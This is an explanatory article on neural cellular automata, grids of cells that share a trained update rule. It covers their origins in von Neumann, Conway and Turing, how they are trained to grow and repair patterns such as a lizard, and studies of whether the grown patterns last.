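# Neural cellular automata as testbeds for self-repairing collective behavior

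## What a neural cellular automaton is and why it is used to study collectives

A neural cellular automaton (NCA) is a grid of cells that all repeatedly run the same small neural network, which computes each cell's next state from its own current state and those of its immediate neighbors. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes until the function produces the desired output. In an NCA, the training goal applies to the whole grid, such as growing into a picture of a lizard or having all the cells settle on the same answer. No cell has access to the state of the whole grid, and no controller assigns roles to the cells. Researchers in biology, machine learning and robotics use NCAs to study how local interactions produce large-scale order and how well that order survives damage.

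### Cellular automata and the Game of Life

Cellular automata are much older than the networks. As Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, defined one, it needs a space of cells with a list of neighbors for each, a finite list of states, a starting arrangement, and a rule that gives a cell's state at time *t* + 1 from its own state and its neighbors' states at time *t*. Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), in *A New Kind of Network?*, write this as

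$$s_{i,t+1} = R[N(s_{i,t})]$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is the state of cell *i* at time *t*, *N* picks out its neighborhood, and *R* is the rule. In the usual case *R* is the same for every cell.

The best-known example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented and Gardner (1970) popularized in *The Game of Life, Part I*. Each square, or cell, of an endless checkerboard is either live or empty and has eight neighbors. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors and dies otherwise. An empty cell becomes live if it has exactly three live neighbors. All cells update at the same time.

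These rules are short, but it is very hard to foresee what they will do. Conway followed one five-cell figure, the R pentomino, for 460 steps without learning its fate, and computer runs later showed that it settles down after 1,103. Small changes at the start can matter a great deal. Seven cells in the shape of an H die out on the sixth step. Moving the middle cell up by one turns the H into an arch, which settles after 173 steps into thirteen separate small objects.

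### When the rule is a trained network

Conway found his rules by long experiment, and that approach does not scale. A cell and its eight neighbors, each live or empty, can form 512 arrangements, and a rule has to assign an outcome to every one of them. That makes $2^{512}$ possible rules, or roughly 1 followed by 154 zeros. (For a single row of on/off cells with one neighbor on each side the count is only 256, few enough to look at one by one.)

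Anyone who wants a particular behavior therefore has to find a rule that produces it, which engineers call an inverse problem. Burks considered this harder than finding interesting starting arrangements for a known rule, and compared it to a scientist's search for the law behind an observed phenomenon. Wolfram (2002) was more pessimistic. In *A New Kind of Science*, he judged that no realistic computation could systematically work back from behavior to rule, probably not even in principle.

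An NCA gets around the difficulty by putting a network where the table of rules used to be. Spitznagel and Keuper give the new form as

$$s_{i,t+1} = s_{i,t} + f_\phi[N(s_{i,t})]$$

so that the network $f$, with parameters $\phi$, computes a change to add to the cell's present state. This trained network is the update rule. The cell state also changes in kind. Instead of live or empty it is a list of numbers that can vary smoothly, some of them visible, such as color, and others "hidden channels" without any assigned meaning, which serve as memory and signals. The smoothness matters because a slight change to the parameters now makes a slight change to the final picture. A computer can work out which changes bring the picture nearer to the target, apply them, run the grid again and repeat.

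Alexander Mordvintsev, the Google researcher who proposed the model, compared the task to designing a brick instead of a cathedral (Quanta Magazine, *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of 'Game of Life'*, 2025). The right brick will make the cathedral when shaken together with many others for long enough.

Wolfram meant recovering the extremely simple rule that actually produced some behavior, so this does not quite refute him. Training accepts any rule that works, and it has many parameters to find one with. The network in the first NCAs had about 8,000, whereas 25 would be enough to express the Game of Life as a network, according to Quanta Magazine. The drawback is that the resulting rule was not written by a person and can't simply be read.

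Each cell's update is still local. A cell at the tip of the lizard's tail runs the same network as a cell in its eye, and only their states differ. In the standard design, the starting grid contains no map or coordinates, so the cells have to derive their positions from signals as the pattern grows. *Learning Developmental Scaffoldings to Guide Self-Organisation* (2026) treats NCAs as a clean baseline because the cells produce any spatial order that appears.

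### From von Neumann to the French flag

The mathematician John von Neumann asked what logical organization would allow a machine to build a copy of itself. He first imagined a machine floating on a lake among loose parts, which it would recognize, pick up and join. According to Burks, modeling these physical actions added complexity but taught little, and von Neumann adopted his colleague Stanislaw Ulam's suggestion of using a grid of cells. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Burks completed after von Neumann's death, describes a grid in which each cell has four neighbors and 29 possible states. By Gardner's account, the self-copying configuration takes up about 200,000 cells.

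Von Neumann worked out his rule by reasoning and deliberately kept the number of states small. Burks pointed out that self-reproduction would not be hard to achieve if every cell contained a full computer. So when a collective does something impressive, part of the ability may lie within the individual cells. Von Neumann also wrote at length about making reliable systems from unreliable components, but died before he could study self-reproduction in grids whose rules involve chance.

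Neural cellular automata also have roots in biology. In *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis*, Turing (1952) asked how an almost uniform tissue could develop a pattern. He proposed that chemicals, which he called "morphogens", react within cells and diffuse between them. Diffusion into a cell depends only on the amounts in that cell and its neighbors, so the model is local in the same sense as a cellular automaton.

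Turing's smallest example has two cells and two morphogens, X and Y. Reactions make X at the rate 5X − 6Y + 1 and Y at the rate 6X − 7Y + 1, and both rates are zero when X and Y equal 1. A slight disturbance might set X = 1.06 and Y = 1.02 in the first cell, and X = 0.94 and Y = 0.98 in the second. In the first cell, reactions then add X at the rate 0.18 and Y at 0.22. Diffusion removes X at only 0.06 but Y at 0.18, because Y spreads nine times as readily. The first cell therefore gains X at 0.12 and Y at 0.04, and the second loses them at the same rates, so the small difference between the cells grows and a pattern begins to form. Turing called his model of the embryo a simplification and an idealization, "and consequently a falsification", and the same is true of the models that followed.

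Turing's equations produce spots and waves, but they offer no direct way to specify a particular pattern, so someone had to search for rules that would produce it. In the 1990s, Melanie Mitchell, Jim Crutchfield and Peter Hraber at the Santa Fe Institute searched with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the better rules of each generation and varies them. Their automata had to determine whether most cells had started live or dead, although each cell could read only its neighbors. According to Quanta Magazine, regions of live and dead cells grew and shrank until the majority state took over. *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata* (1998) was motivated by the lack of a method for programming this kind of parallel computation.

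The closest forerunner of the NCA is Miller's *Evolving a Self-Repairing, Self-Regulating, French Flag Organism* (2004). The biologist Lewis Wolpert had used the flag to pose the problem of how cells turn blue, white or red according to their position. A companion paper, Miller and Thomson's *Beyond the Complexity Ceiling*, explains the method. Every cell runs the same evolved program, a circuit of logic gates. Its inputs are the types of the cell and its eight neighbors, and the local levels of a diffusing chemical. Its outputs determine whether the cell lives, dies, changes type or grows into neighboring squares, and how much chemical it makes. Evolution ran 20 times for 30,000 generations each, and a program's score for the French flag depended on how well its grid matched the target at steps 7 to 10. The best program grew a flag from one cell, and the flag stopped changing at step 8.

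It also repaired itself after severe damage, although its score measured only how closely undamaged growth matched the target. In the same experiments, a German flag that kept growing filled in a large hole but kept some scars. Two other German flag programs had scored higher but quickly stopped looking like flags after the scored steps, so a good score at chosen steps was evidently a poor guide to later behavior. Miller and Thomson also scattered cells running a foreign program through one of their flags, and early signs were that the original cells smothered them. They gave no measurements for this informal trial, but it anticipates later experiments with corrupted cells, which run a different update rule from the rest of the collective.

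### The 2020 article and its biological question

*Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev, Randazzo, Niklasson and colleagues, 2020) replaced evolved circuits with a trained network and gave the field its name. Co-author Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, had written to Mordvintsev in 2015 about applying neural networks to regeneration.

Levin asked how a collective of cells "knows" what to build and when to stop. Salamanders regrow limbs, and an early mammalian embryo cut in two becomes two complete animals. Biologists can name many genes that regeneration requires, but a list of genes does not explain how cells rebuild a leg to the right shape and then stop growing. Researchers can also alter a flatworm so that it has two heads, and when they later cut it up in plain water, the pieces grow into two-headed worms again. Mordvintsev and colleagues take this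 as evidence that DNA does not hard-code the target shape, and that a physiological circuit stores it as a kind of setpoint that experimenters can rewrite.

Their model is a simplified version of this situation, with one seed cell, one shared rule and a target picture. Ken Stanley, an AI researcher who has studied evolution, told Quanta Magazine that the comparison with biology calls for caution, because training pulls the grid toward a picture chosen beforehand, whereas evolution had no such target. A trained rule can therefore show that local exchanges are enough to build and repair a shape, without being the rule that living tissue uses.

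### Attractors and basins of attraction

Two terms from the theory of dynamical systems, the mathematics of things that change over time by a fixed law, help define "repair" for such a grid. An attractor is a state to which nearby states return, like a ball's resting place at the bottom of a bowl. Its basin of attraction is the set of all states that lead to it, which for the ball means every place from which it ends up at the bottom. The ball returns to the bottom after a push that leaves it inside the bowl, but a push over the rim sends it somewhere else, possibly into another bowl.

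For an NCA, the ball's position represents every number in every cell of the grid. Mordvintsev and colleagues used grids of 64 by 64 cells with 16 numbers per cell, so the position has 65,536 coordinates. Erasing part of the lizard moves the ball, and the lizard regrows if the ball is still in the basin.

The Game of Life has a small example of this. Four live cells in a two-by-two square, called a block, never change. If one is deleted, the empty corner has exactly three live neighbors, so the next step restores it. If two are deleted, the pattern is outside the block's basin. The remaining pair dies at the next step, leaving an empty board, which is another resting state.

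An attractor can also be a set of states that the system visits in turn, like a ball circling in a groove. In the 1980s, Wolfram sorted cellular automata by their long-run behavior and compared three of his classes to the resting points, repeating cycles and chaotic attractors of continuous systems. So a picture that pulses gently forever may be as stable an attractor as one that stands still.

Nobody can try every starting state of a grid with 65,536 coordinates, so an experiment on damage can only sample the basin. A picture the builder did not want can also be an attractor with a wide basin, just as the two-headed worm reliably regrows its second head.

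### Collectives, robustness and testbeds

A collective here means a group of units that each act on local information and together produce a result that none of them controls. Cells in a body are one example. In *Thread*, an introduction to a series of articles on self-organizing systems, Mordvintsev, Randazzo, Niklasson and colleagues (2020) also include tribes and governments. Their stated aim is to learn "agent-level policies that satisfy system-level objectives", which restates the inverse problem in machine learning terms.

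Robustness is the degree to which a collective keeps or regains a specified property under a specified disturbance. The property and the disturbance both need to be specified because a grid that regrows an erased tail may still fail when a few cells run the wrong rule, and cells that agree on an answer under any disturbance may agree on the wrong one.

A testbed is a simplified system that experimenters can fully control and measure, built to study something that is hard to isolate in the systems people care about. An NCA works well as a testbed because experimenters can copy it exactly, damage it, swap the rule in chosen cells, and record every number at every step.

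*Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata* (Singh, 2026) illustrates the value of that control. Singh trained rings of 50 cells to agree on whether 1s or 0s had been in the majority at the start, the same kind of task that Mitchell's group had used. He then divided the cells into two "languages" and scrambled the hidden channels wherever a cell read a neighbor of the other language, using one parameter to set the amount of scrambling. More scrambling delayed agreement, especially in larger rings. A rule trained with many amounts of scrambling kept its accuracy at all of them, while a rule trained on a single language lost some, though the gap was modest. In a human organization, nobody could vary the mismatch between languages and hold everything else fixed. Singh's experiment did not fully isolate the mismatch either, because he also reversed the sign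 of every vote that crossed the language border, which made neighbors of the other language misleading as well as hard to read.

Mordvintsev and colleagues conjectured that models like theirs might help in designing reliable, self-organizing agents, such as a sheet of tiny computers that recovers its overall state after many of them fail. Developers now also run groups of AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that carry out tasks and pass work to one another. These groups need to keep to a shared goal even when some members fail or work toward something else. Experiments can establish how robust trained grids are and how they can be corrupted. Whether the results apply to groups of AI agents also depends on how much an agent has in common with a cell that has a few thousand parameters.

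## Building and training a collective that grows a pattern

Most NCA builders start from the design in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*. *On Growth and Form, and Function* (Hartl, Montero and colleagues, 2026), for instance, used the same architecture as the base for about 25,000 separately adapted update rules. The design combines an update step that every cell repeats with a training procedure that finds the weights for that step.

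### One update step

Each cell stores 16 numbers. The first three are its red, green and blue values. The fourth, alpha, marks whether the cell belongs to the pattern, and in the target picture it is 1 inside the shape and 0 in the background. The other 12 are hidden channels. A cell with an alpha above 0.1 counts as mature, and a cell below that level counts as growing if it touches a mature one. All other cells are empty.

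A step begins with perception. For each of the 16 channels, the cell compares its surroundings from left to right and from top to bottom, using a standard tool of image processing called a Sobel filter. The horizontal filter multiplies the values in the three-by-three neighborhood by these weights and adds up the results:

$$\text{Sobel}_x=\begin{bmatrix}-1&0&1\\-2&0&2\\-1&0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

If the three cells on the right hold 1 in some channel and the three on the left hold 0, the horizontal filter gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. If both sides hold the same values, it gives 0. The vertical filter uses the same weights turned on their side. The cell's own 16 numbers also pass through unchanged (the "identity" filter), which makes 16 × 3 = 48 inputs. The two directional filters condense the eight neighbors' 128 numbers to 32, so a cell senses slopes rather than individual neighbors. Mordvintsev and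 his co-authors chose slopes because living cells often rely on chemical gradients for guidance.

The 48 inputs go to a layer of 128 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of them and replaces a negative result with zero. A final layer combines the 128 results into 16 numbers, which are the proposed change to the cell state. These numbers can be negative, so the rule can lower or raise a value. The weights of the final layer start at zero, so the grid doesn't change before training.

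Each cell then applies its change with a probability of 0.5, the update rate, and otherwise keeps its present state. Skipping updates at random removes the need for a clock that all cells share. The formula from the previous section becomes

$$s_{i,t+1} = s_{i,t} + m_{i,t}\, f_\phi[N(s_{i,t})]$$

where $m_{i,t}$ is 1 if cell *i* updates at step *t* and 0 if it does not.

Finally, the program sets all 16 numbers to zero in any cell that has no mature cell in its three-by-three neighborhood. This prevents empty cells from holding hidden information and taking part in the computation. It also means that a pattern can spread only from its own edge.

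The rule has 8,336 parameters. The first layer has 48 × 128 = 6,144 weights and 128 biases, which are constants added to the sums. The final layer has 128 × 16 = 2,048 weights and 16 biases. Mordvintsev and colleagues estimated that a tiny computer acting as one cell would need about 10 kilobytes to store these parameters and its control code.

### How far a signal travels

A cell reads only its immediate neighbors, including diagonal ones, so information moves at most one cell per step. The first target patterns measured 40 by 40 cells and grew from a seed in the middle, about 20 steps from the edges and corners. Growing the full pattern therefore takes at least about 20 steps under any rule.

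A signal takes between 20 and 40 steps to travel from the center to the edge. Along a single line of cells it would take about 40, because skipped updates make each cell wait two steps on average before passing the signal on, but the signal follows many routes at once and the fastest one determines when it arrives. A signal back to the center takes just as long. Mordvintsev and his co-authors ran the grid for 64 to 96 steps in training, which leaves time for the pattern to spread and for its parts to adjust to one another.

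### Training it to grow

The basic procedure is as follows.

1. Set every cell in a 64-by-64 grid to zero, except for a seed in the center. Give the seed an alpha of 1 and set its hidden channels to 1 as well. Leave its color at zero, which is black.
2. Pick a random number of steps *T* between 64 and 96, and run the grid for that long.
3. Compare the result with the target picture and compute the loss, a single number for how wrong the result is.
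4. Adjust the weights slightly so as to reduce the loss, and start again.

The loss is the average squared difference between the grid and the target $y$ over all cells and the four visible channels:

$$L = \frac{1}{4HW}\sum_{i}\;\sum_{c\,\in\,\{R,G,B,\alpha\}} \left(s^{c}_{i,T} - y^{c}_{i}\right)^2$$

Here *H* and *W* are the grid's height and width. The hidden channels do not appear in the formula, so the cells can use them for any signals that help reduce the error.

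Step 4 uses backpropagation through time. The computer records the whole run, then works backward from the final picture to calculate how a small change in each weight, applied at every step, would have affected the loss. Lemke, Ihm and colleagues, in *Applications of Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), make this kind of training part of their definition of an NCA. They require the goal to depend on at least two consecutive updates, with the output of one serving as the input of the next, which excludes a network that has only learned to imitate single steps. In the original experiments, the loss sometimes jumped late in training, and the remedy was to rescale the corrections to each group of weights to a standard size.

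The record of the run takes up a lot of memory. Spitznagel and Keuper compared an NCA of 19,376 parameters with a U-Net of 2.8 million, a common type of image network that produces its output in a single pass. Although the NCA ran for only 32 steps, training it took 2.8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.2 gigabytes for the U-Net, and each training step took eight times as long.

This basic procedure rewards a correct picture only between steps 64 and 96, much as Miller scored his flags only from steps 7 to 10. Many of the resulting patterns later decay or grow without limit.

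### The sample pool

The sample pool gives short training runs a similar effect to much longer runs with several checks of the picture along the way. Longer runs would need more memory for every added step. The pool starts as 1,024 grids, all of them seeds. Each round of training draws a small batch from the pool (32 grids in the published outline of the code), replaces the batch's highest-loss grid with a fresh seed, runs and trains on the batch as before, and puts the resulting grids back. Some runs therefore start from a finished lizard, and their loss is low only if the lizard stays intact.

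The fresh seed ensures that the rule can still grow a pattern from scratch. Replacing the worst grid instead of a random one also removes failures from the pool, and Mordvintsev and his co-authors found that this made early training more stable.

With batches of eight, the pool reseeds one grid in eight each round, so a grid goes through eight runs on average between reseedings, or roughly 640 steps at about 80 steps per run. Training still backpropagates through only one run at a time, so the rule never trains on a 640-step history as a whole. But it does train on states that are hundreds of steps old, including odd, half-finished shapes produced by its own earlier mistakes.

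Spitznagel and Keuper trained one of their models with and without a pool. After damage, the version trained with the pool recovered 59 percent of the lost quality, while the other version's picture kept getting worse.

### Damage training

Damage training adds one operation to the pool. From a batch of eight, the program replaces the worst grid with a seed as before. In the three grids with the lowest loss, it then sets all 16 numbers to zero in every cell inside a randomly placed circle. It leaves the other four grids unchanged, so every batch contains one pattern to grow, three to repair and four to complete or maintain.

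The loss stays the same, with no extra term for repair. Damaged grids are added as starting points from which the cells have to reach the target, which is meant to widen the target's basin of attraction. Because the three best grids are the ones damaged, the erased circles mostly fall on finished patterns, at least after training is well under way. The holes contain no living cells or hidden information, so the pattern has to grow back into them from the rim.

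The training recipe has hardly changed since. *Transient State Reorganization and Cell Differentiation* (2026) used a pool of 1,024 grids and 8,000 rounds of training. Each round used a batch of eight grids, with one reset to the seed and three damaged, and ran them for 64 to 96 steps.

### What a cell should perceive

The Sobel filters stay fixed during training. A builder can also widen the neighborhood, use a different mechanism, or let the network learn its own filters. Spitznagel and Keuper compared these options while keeping the rest of the system the same. Each model learned to grow five emojis, and an extra input to every cell specified which one to grow. The researchers erased a circle from the picture after step 149 and measured the picture again at step 449.

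Their error measure, LPIPS, compares two pictures using the features a pretrained image network detects in them, and lower is better. Recovery is the share of the error added by the damage that the grid then removes, so 100 percent means a return to its quality before the damage.

| Perception | Parameters | Error before damage | Error at the end | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Sobel filters | 8,000 | 0.124 | 0.144 | 85% |
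| Learned 3×3 filters | 23,000 | 0.060 | 0.128 | 59% |
| Learned 3×3 filters with movable reading points | 27,000 | 0.035 | 0.041 | 96% |
| Learned 5×5 filters | 51,000 | 0.025 | 0.042 | 90% |
| Learned 3×3 plus spread-out 5×5 filters | 71,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 98% |
| 3×3 attention | 80,000 | 0.010 | 0.026 | 86% |

Repair did not improve as consistently with richer perception as Spitznagel and Keuper conclude. Before the damage, grids with learned 3×3 filters had half the error of grids with Sobel filters. After the damage, they recovered much less of what they had lost, but their final picture was still closer to the target. Both results are possible because recovery is measured relative to each grid's own quality before the damage.

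The comparison also doesn't show what caused the improvement. The models with richer perception have up to ten times as many parameters. Some also take input from farther away. The spread-out 5×5 filter reads every second cell and reaches four cells away, so signals can travel four times as fast. Any of these differences could explain the better pictures. A wide neighborhood also makes for an easier test of what units can achieve together when each senses only a small area. Lemke and colleagues rule out only a neighborhood that covers the entire image.

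Attention does well without a larger neighborhood. It weighs each neighbor according to the current states of the cells involved, while an ordinary filter's weights are fixed after training. But in a separate benchmark by Spitznagel and Keuper, attention took seven times as long per training step as learned 3×3 filters and used 17.4 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2.8 for the filters. Training was also less stable and needed careful tuning to avoid collapse.

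Adding a Laplacian filter, which measures how far a cell differs from the average of its neighbors, also improves fixed perception and takes less computation. Randazzo, Mordvintsev and Fouts added one in *Growing Steerable Neural Cellular Automata* (2023) and report much faster training and better results. One likely reason is that the Sobel filters miss some differences between a cell and its neighbors. If a cell holds 0 and all eight neighbors hold 1, both Sobel filters give 0, as they would if the cell matched its surroundings, while the Laplacian filter gives 12.

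Fixed filters can also be enough for extremely small rules. Lemke and colleagues describe a model by Mordvintsev and Niklasson that works with as few as 68 parameters.

 That model saves most of its weights by using a single layer in place of the usual two.

### Skipped updates and a sense of direction

The Sobel filters give the cells a shared orientation that does not come from their neighbors. Every cell has the same up and the same right because the program that runs the grid aligns all the filters. Mordvintsev and his co-authors demonstrated this by rotating the filters of a trained model, which then grew its pattern rotated by the same angle without retraining.

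Under an isotropic rule, cells cannot tell one direction from another. If such a grid starts from a single seed and every cell updates at every step, cells in mirror-image positions start out equal, read equal neighborhoods and compute equal changes, so they stay equal. The grid could grow a symmetric pattern like a snowflake, but not a lizard with its tail curled to one side. Random skipping breaks the symmetry, because one of two matching cells will happen to update before the other. The update rate of 0.5 therefore makes the model more realistic and also allows it to grow asymmetric patterns.

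Training has to change too, as nobody can know in advance which way the lizard will face. Randazzo and colleagues compared each grown pattern with the target at every rotation and used the smallest loss:

$$L_{\text{rot}} = \min_{\theta}\; L(\text{grid},\ \text{target turned by } \theta)$$

Their "steerable" cells each have an angle, which the update rule can change, and perceive their surroundings relative to it. This lets a cell distinguish left from right without an external reference direction. Training a stable lizard took 10,000 steps, compared with 30,000 for a fully isotropic model with the same settings. The lizard grew at a different angle in each run and then kept turning slowly, because this loss does not penalize rotation. Starting from two differently colored seeds can fix the direction, since their arrangement determines which way the pattern grows.

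The need for a shared sense of direction matters most outside the simulator. *A Rotation-Invariant Embedded Platform for (Neural) Cellular Automata* (2025) runs an NCA on small robots that act as cells. Each robot reads its own state and the sum of its four neighbors' states, and that sum is the same whichever way the robot faces.

### Particles instead of a grid

*Neural Particle Automata* (Kim, Pajouheshgar and colleagues, 2026) lets the cells move. Each cell is a particle with a position and a state of 16 numbers, and the shared network computes a change to both. A particle has no fixed neighbors, so it takes input from all others within a set radius and gives nearer ones more weight. Its inputs are its own state, the weighted average of the states around it, the slope of each channel, and the direction in which the particles become more crowded. The model keeps the random skipping, the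 pool and the 128-unit layer of the grid model, and its rule has about 11,000 parameters.

Growth here means rearranging a fixed set of 4,096 particles. They start packed into a ball and have to move to form the target. The loss compares the rendered picture with the target but does not assign particles to specific places. As a result, particles usually keep circulating inside the finished shape, even though training also penalizes the total distance they travel.

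Kim and colleagues trained both a particle model and a grid model on the lizard, using a grid of about 120 by 120 so that the number of living cells roughly matched the number of particles. The two models produced pictures of similar quality. The particle model needed 6.2 gigabytes of memory, compared with 11.4 for the grid model, which also uses computation on empty space. But the particle model took twice as long to train, and its training was less stable, diverging early unless they blocked the corrections that ran through the particles' positions.

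The main advantage for experiments on collectives is that a particle remains the same individual as it moves. Kim and colleagues could mix particles that ran separately trained rules and watch them ignore, help or disrupt one another. However, particles cannot divide or merge, so the model cannot represent a body that adds cells where it needs them.

### Sharper pictures from a coarse grid

Larger grids are hard to train because they need much more memory. Doubling the width quadruples the number of cells and doubles the number of steps a signal needs to reach the edge, so the memory needed for backpropagation grows about eightfold. Spitznagel and Keuper measured 14.3 gigabytes for a single 256-by-256 picture. At that rate, a 512-by-512 picture would take more than 100 gigabytes, and their 24-gigabyte graphics card did run out of memory.

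Pajouheshgar, Xu and colleagues, in *Neural Cellular Automata: From Cells to Pixels* (2025), keep the grid small and add a second network, a decoder, to draw the details. For growing patterns, the grid has 96 by 96 cells and the picture 768 by 768 pixels, or 64 pixels per cell. The decoder computes each pixel's color from the pixel's position between the four surrounding cells and a weighted average of those cells' states. It runs only when someone needs a picture, and its output never feeds back into the grid. They train the cells' network, which has 41,000 parameters, together with the decoder, which has 11,000.

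The loss needs two more terms. The first compares the coarse grid's alpha channel directly with the target shape. Only living cells and their neighbors can update, so the model has to learn to spread the pattern before the decoder has anything to draw. The second is a perceptual measure like the one in the table above. It helps because growth varies slightly from run to run, and a model trained with only a pixel-by-pixel loss tends to average the possible outcomes into a blur.

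Spitznagel and Keuper tested another approach, in which a separately trained network compresses the picture and the NCA works on the compressed version. This cut the memory needed for a 256-by-256 picture from 14.3 gigabytes to about 0.5.

With either method, part of the final quality comes from outside the collective. When Pajouheshgar and colleagues swapped the decoders of models trained on different textures, the overall layout came from the grid and the fine detail from the decoder. A sharp picture is therefore weaker evidence of coordination among the cells than in the 2020 design, where each pixel is a cell and the shared rule has to produce every detail. Because the decoder works from only a small part of the grid at a time, faint outlines of the coarse grid sometimes show in the picture.

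## Checking that a grown pattern lasts

A pattern is scored during training somewhere between steps 64 and 96, but builders usually want it to last for as long as the program runs. Rules trained only to grow a pattern often fail to maintain it. *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* reports that when such rules ran for longer, some patterns died out, some kept growing, and a few happened to stay almost the same.

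The loss depends only on the picture at the step where a training run stops. Suppose the picture is a single number that starts at 0 and has a target of 1. At each step, one rule adds 1/80, while another closes 5 percent of the remaining gap. After 80 steps, the adding rule has reached exactly 1 and the gap-closing rule about 0.98, so the loss at step 80 is lower for the adding rule. After 160 steps, the adding rule has reached 2 and the gap-closing rule about 0.9997.

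Varying the length of the runs, as the standard procedure does, would expose the adding rule, but not a rule that uses a hidden channel as a slow timer, holds the picture until step 100 and then lets it decay. The loss doesn't measure hidden channels, and no run from the seed reaches step 100. The sample pool helps by applying the loss at much later steps.

### How many patterns hold

In *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?*, Zuo, Shi and Liu (2026) counted how often patterns fail. They trained 30 models of the standard design to grow a flower or a heart. Ten were trained with growth only, ten with a pool, and ten with a pool and damage. All 30 had an average squared error below 0.02 at step 96. They then ran the models to step 4,096, more than 40 times the longest training run, and classed a surviving pattern as retained if its error was at most 0.15.

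| Training | Error below 0.02 at step 96 | Retained at step 4,096 | Error below 0.02 at step 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth only | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Pool | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pool and damage | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The last column applies the stricter limit to their results for each model. The 0.15 limit is lenient, since even an empty grid has an error of only about 0.06 on the flower. One growth-only flower counts as retained with an error of 0.05, hardly better than an empty grid. The other four had errors of 0.24 to 0.39, which are so much worse than an empty grid's that the patterns must contain a lot that doesn't belong there. These flowers had therefore not simply faded.

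A low training loss does not guarantee that a pattern will last either. Zuo and colleagues also trained ten pool models in which every cell updated at every step. Seven failed at step 96, six of them with an empty grid, although the loss had dipped below 0.001 in all nine available training logs. The researchers repeated one of the failed runs and saved a rule after 1,053 rounds of training. That rule still kept its flower at step 4,096, whereas the finished rule's flower was dead by step 47. Two of the failed set-ups succeeded when the researchers made each training correction smaller, so training can work when all cells update at once, but it is fragile.

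Skipped updates matter less after training. All ten pool models trained with skipping also kept their patterns for 4,096 steps when every cell updated at every step.

Skipping updates does not always stabilize a grid, however. Zuo and colleagues worked out a simple case exactly, in which each cell holds one number and an update adds a fraction *c* of the summed differences between its four neighbors and itself. On a checkerboard of +1 and −1 with *c* = 0.5, the differences for a cell at +1 add up to −8, so an update moves it by −4, to −3. If cells update with a probability of 0.25, the cell's average next value is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0, so the disturbance seems to vanish. But its average square is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3, up from 1, so the disturbance in an actual run has grown. In simulations, grids with this setting never settled. Stability is therefore safer to judge from single runs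 than from an average over many.

### Does a settled pattern stand still?

A picture that stops changing suggests a fixed point, a state that the update rule leaves exactly as it is. In *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, Kvalsund and Stovold (2026) tested whether this was true of the green lizard from the 2020 article, which they call a gecko. They trained three models with a pool and damage, and the models differed only in their random initialization. Every cell updated at every step, because randomly skipping updates requires a more complicated theory of attractors.

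In the run they plotted, the gecko was complete by step 60, but the full state of the grid kept shifting until about step 1,000. They therefore let the models settle for 2,000 to 4,000 steps before taking measurements with three tools.

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a state moves most. The gecko's area of the grid holds 25,600 numbers, yet two directions accounted for over 95 percent of the variation in model 1. The state's path is a closed loop that fits into an area of 0.016 by 0.017. Colors run from 0 to 1, so this motion would be too small to notice in the picture.

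A Fourier spectrum splits motion into regular oscillations and shows the strength of each frequency. A single rhythm gives a peak at its own frequency and often at multiples of it. Quasi-periodic motion, which combines rhythms that never exactly repeat together, also gives peaks at sums and differences of the basic frequencies. Chaotic motion spreads its strength over a broad range of frequencies. Kvalsund and Stovold removed every peak that they could explain as a multiple or combination of others, and counted the frequencies that remained.

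Lyapunov exponents measure how fast small disturbances grow or shrink. If two copies of the grid start a tiny distance $\delta_0$ apart, then after *t* steps their distance is roughly

$$\delta_t \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ is the leading exponent. A positive value means chaos. A negative value means that disturbances fade, with a half-life of $\ln 2/|\lambda|$ steps. On a closed loop the leading exponent is zero, because a push along the loop only puts the system ahead of or behind its schedule. The researchers estimated the exponents over 10,000 steps, scaling the disturbance back to its original size after each step.

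| Model | Directions for 95% of the variation | Basic frequencies | Leading exponents | Half-life from the first exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.0, −0.002 | none |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | −0.005, −0.005, −0.007, −0.007 | 139 steps |
| 3 | 17 | 3 | −0.009, −0.014 | 77 steps |

In model 3, a small disturbance has a half-life of 0.693 / 0.009, or about 77 steps, and would take about 510 steps to shrink to 1 percent of its original size. Model 1 repeats a single cycle, while models 2 and 3 appear to be quasi-periodic. None of the models settled to a fixed point, and none was chaotic.

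The exponents of models 2 and 3 don't quite fit quasi-periodic motion, which should have several exponents of zero. The motion might instead have been slowly dying down, so Kvalsund and Stovold ran both models for 60,000 steps and regularly added up the distances between the states and the center of the path. If the motion in model 2 had halved every 139 steps, it would have halved more than 400 times. Instead, the sum stayed around 726 (standard deviation 0.4). For model 3, it stayed around 344 (standard deviation 0.8). They concluded that the true exponents were probably zero and that the estimates were slightly off.

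That makes 77 steps a rough time scale at best, and it limits how well exponents can show that a pattern lasts. If the method can estimate a true zero as −0.009, it could also miss a true value of +0.001. At that rate a disturbance would double every 693 steps, which only a long run would reveal.

Three models of one picture are a small sample, and all three ran without skipped updates. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance in Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Masumori, Sato and Ikegami, 2026) supports the same conclusion with eight lizard models. Their hidden channels kept fluctuating long after the lizard was finished, at update rates from 0.2 to 1. At a rate of 1, no updates are randomly skipped, so the rule itself must produce the fluctuations. Values varied by about 0.0001 in the quietest cells and about 0.01 in the most active.

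### Coming back to a different state

Kvalsund and Stovold also disturbed their settled geckos. After they added slight random noise to the living cells, models 1 and 3 returned to their original paths in all five trials. When they erased a circle, as in damage training, the gecko always grew back, but some runs settled into a second path. In model 1, the center of this path was 0.6 away from the original's, compared with 0.0009 for a run that returned to the original path. In model 3, the distances were 1.7 and 0.004, and the second path also had a different shape.

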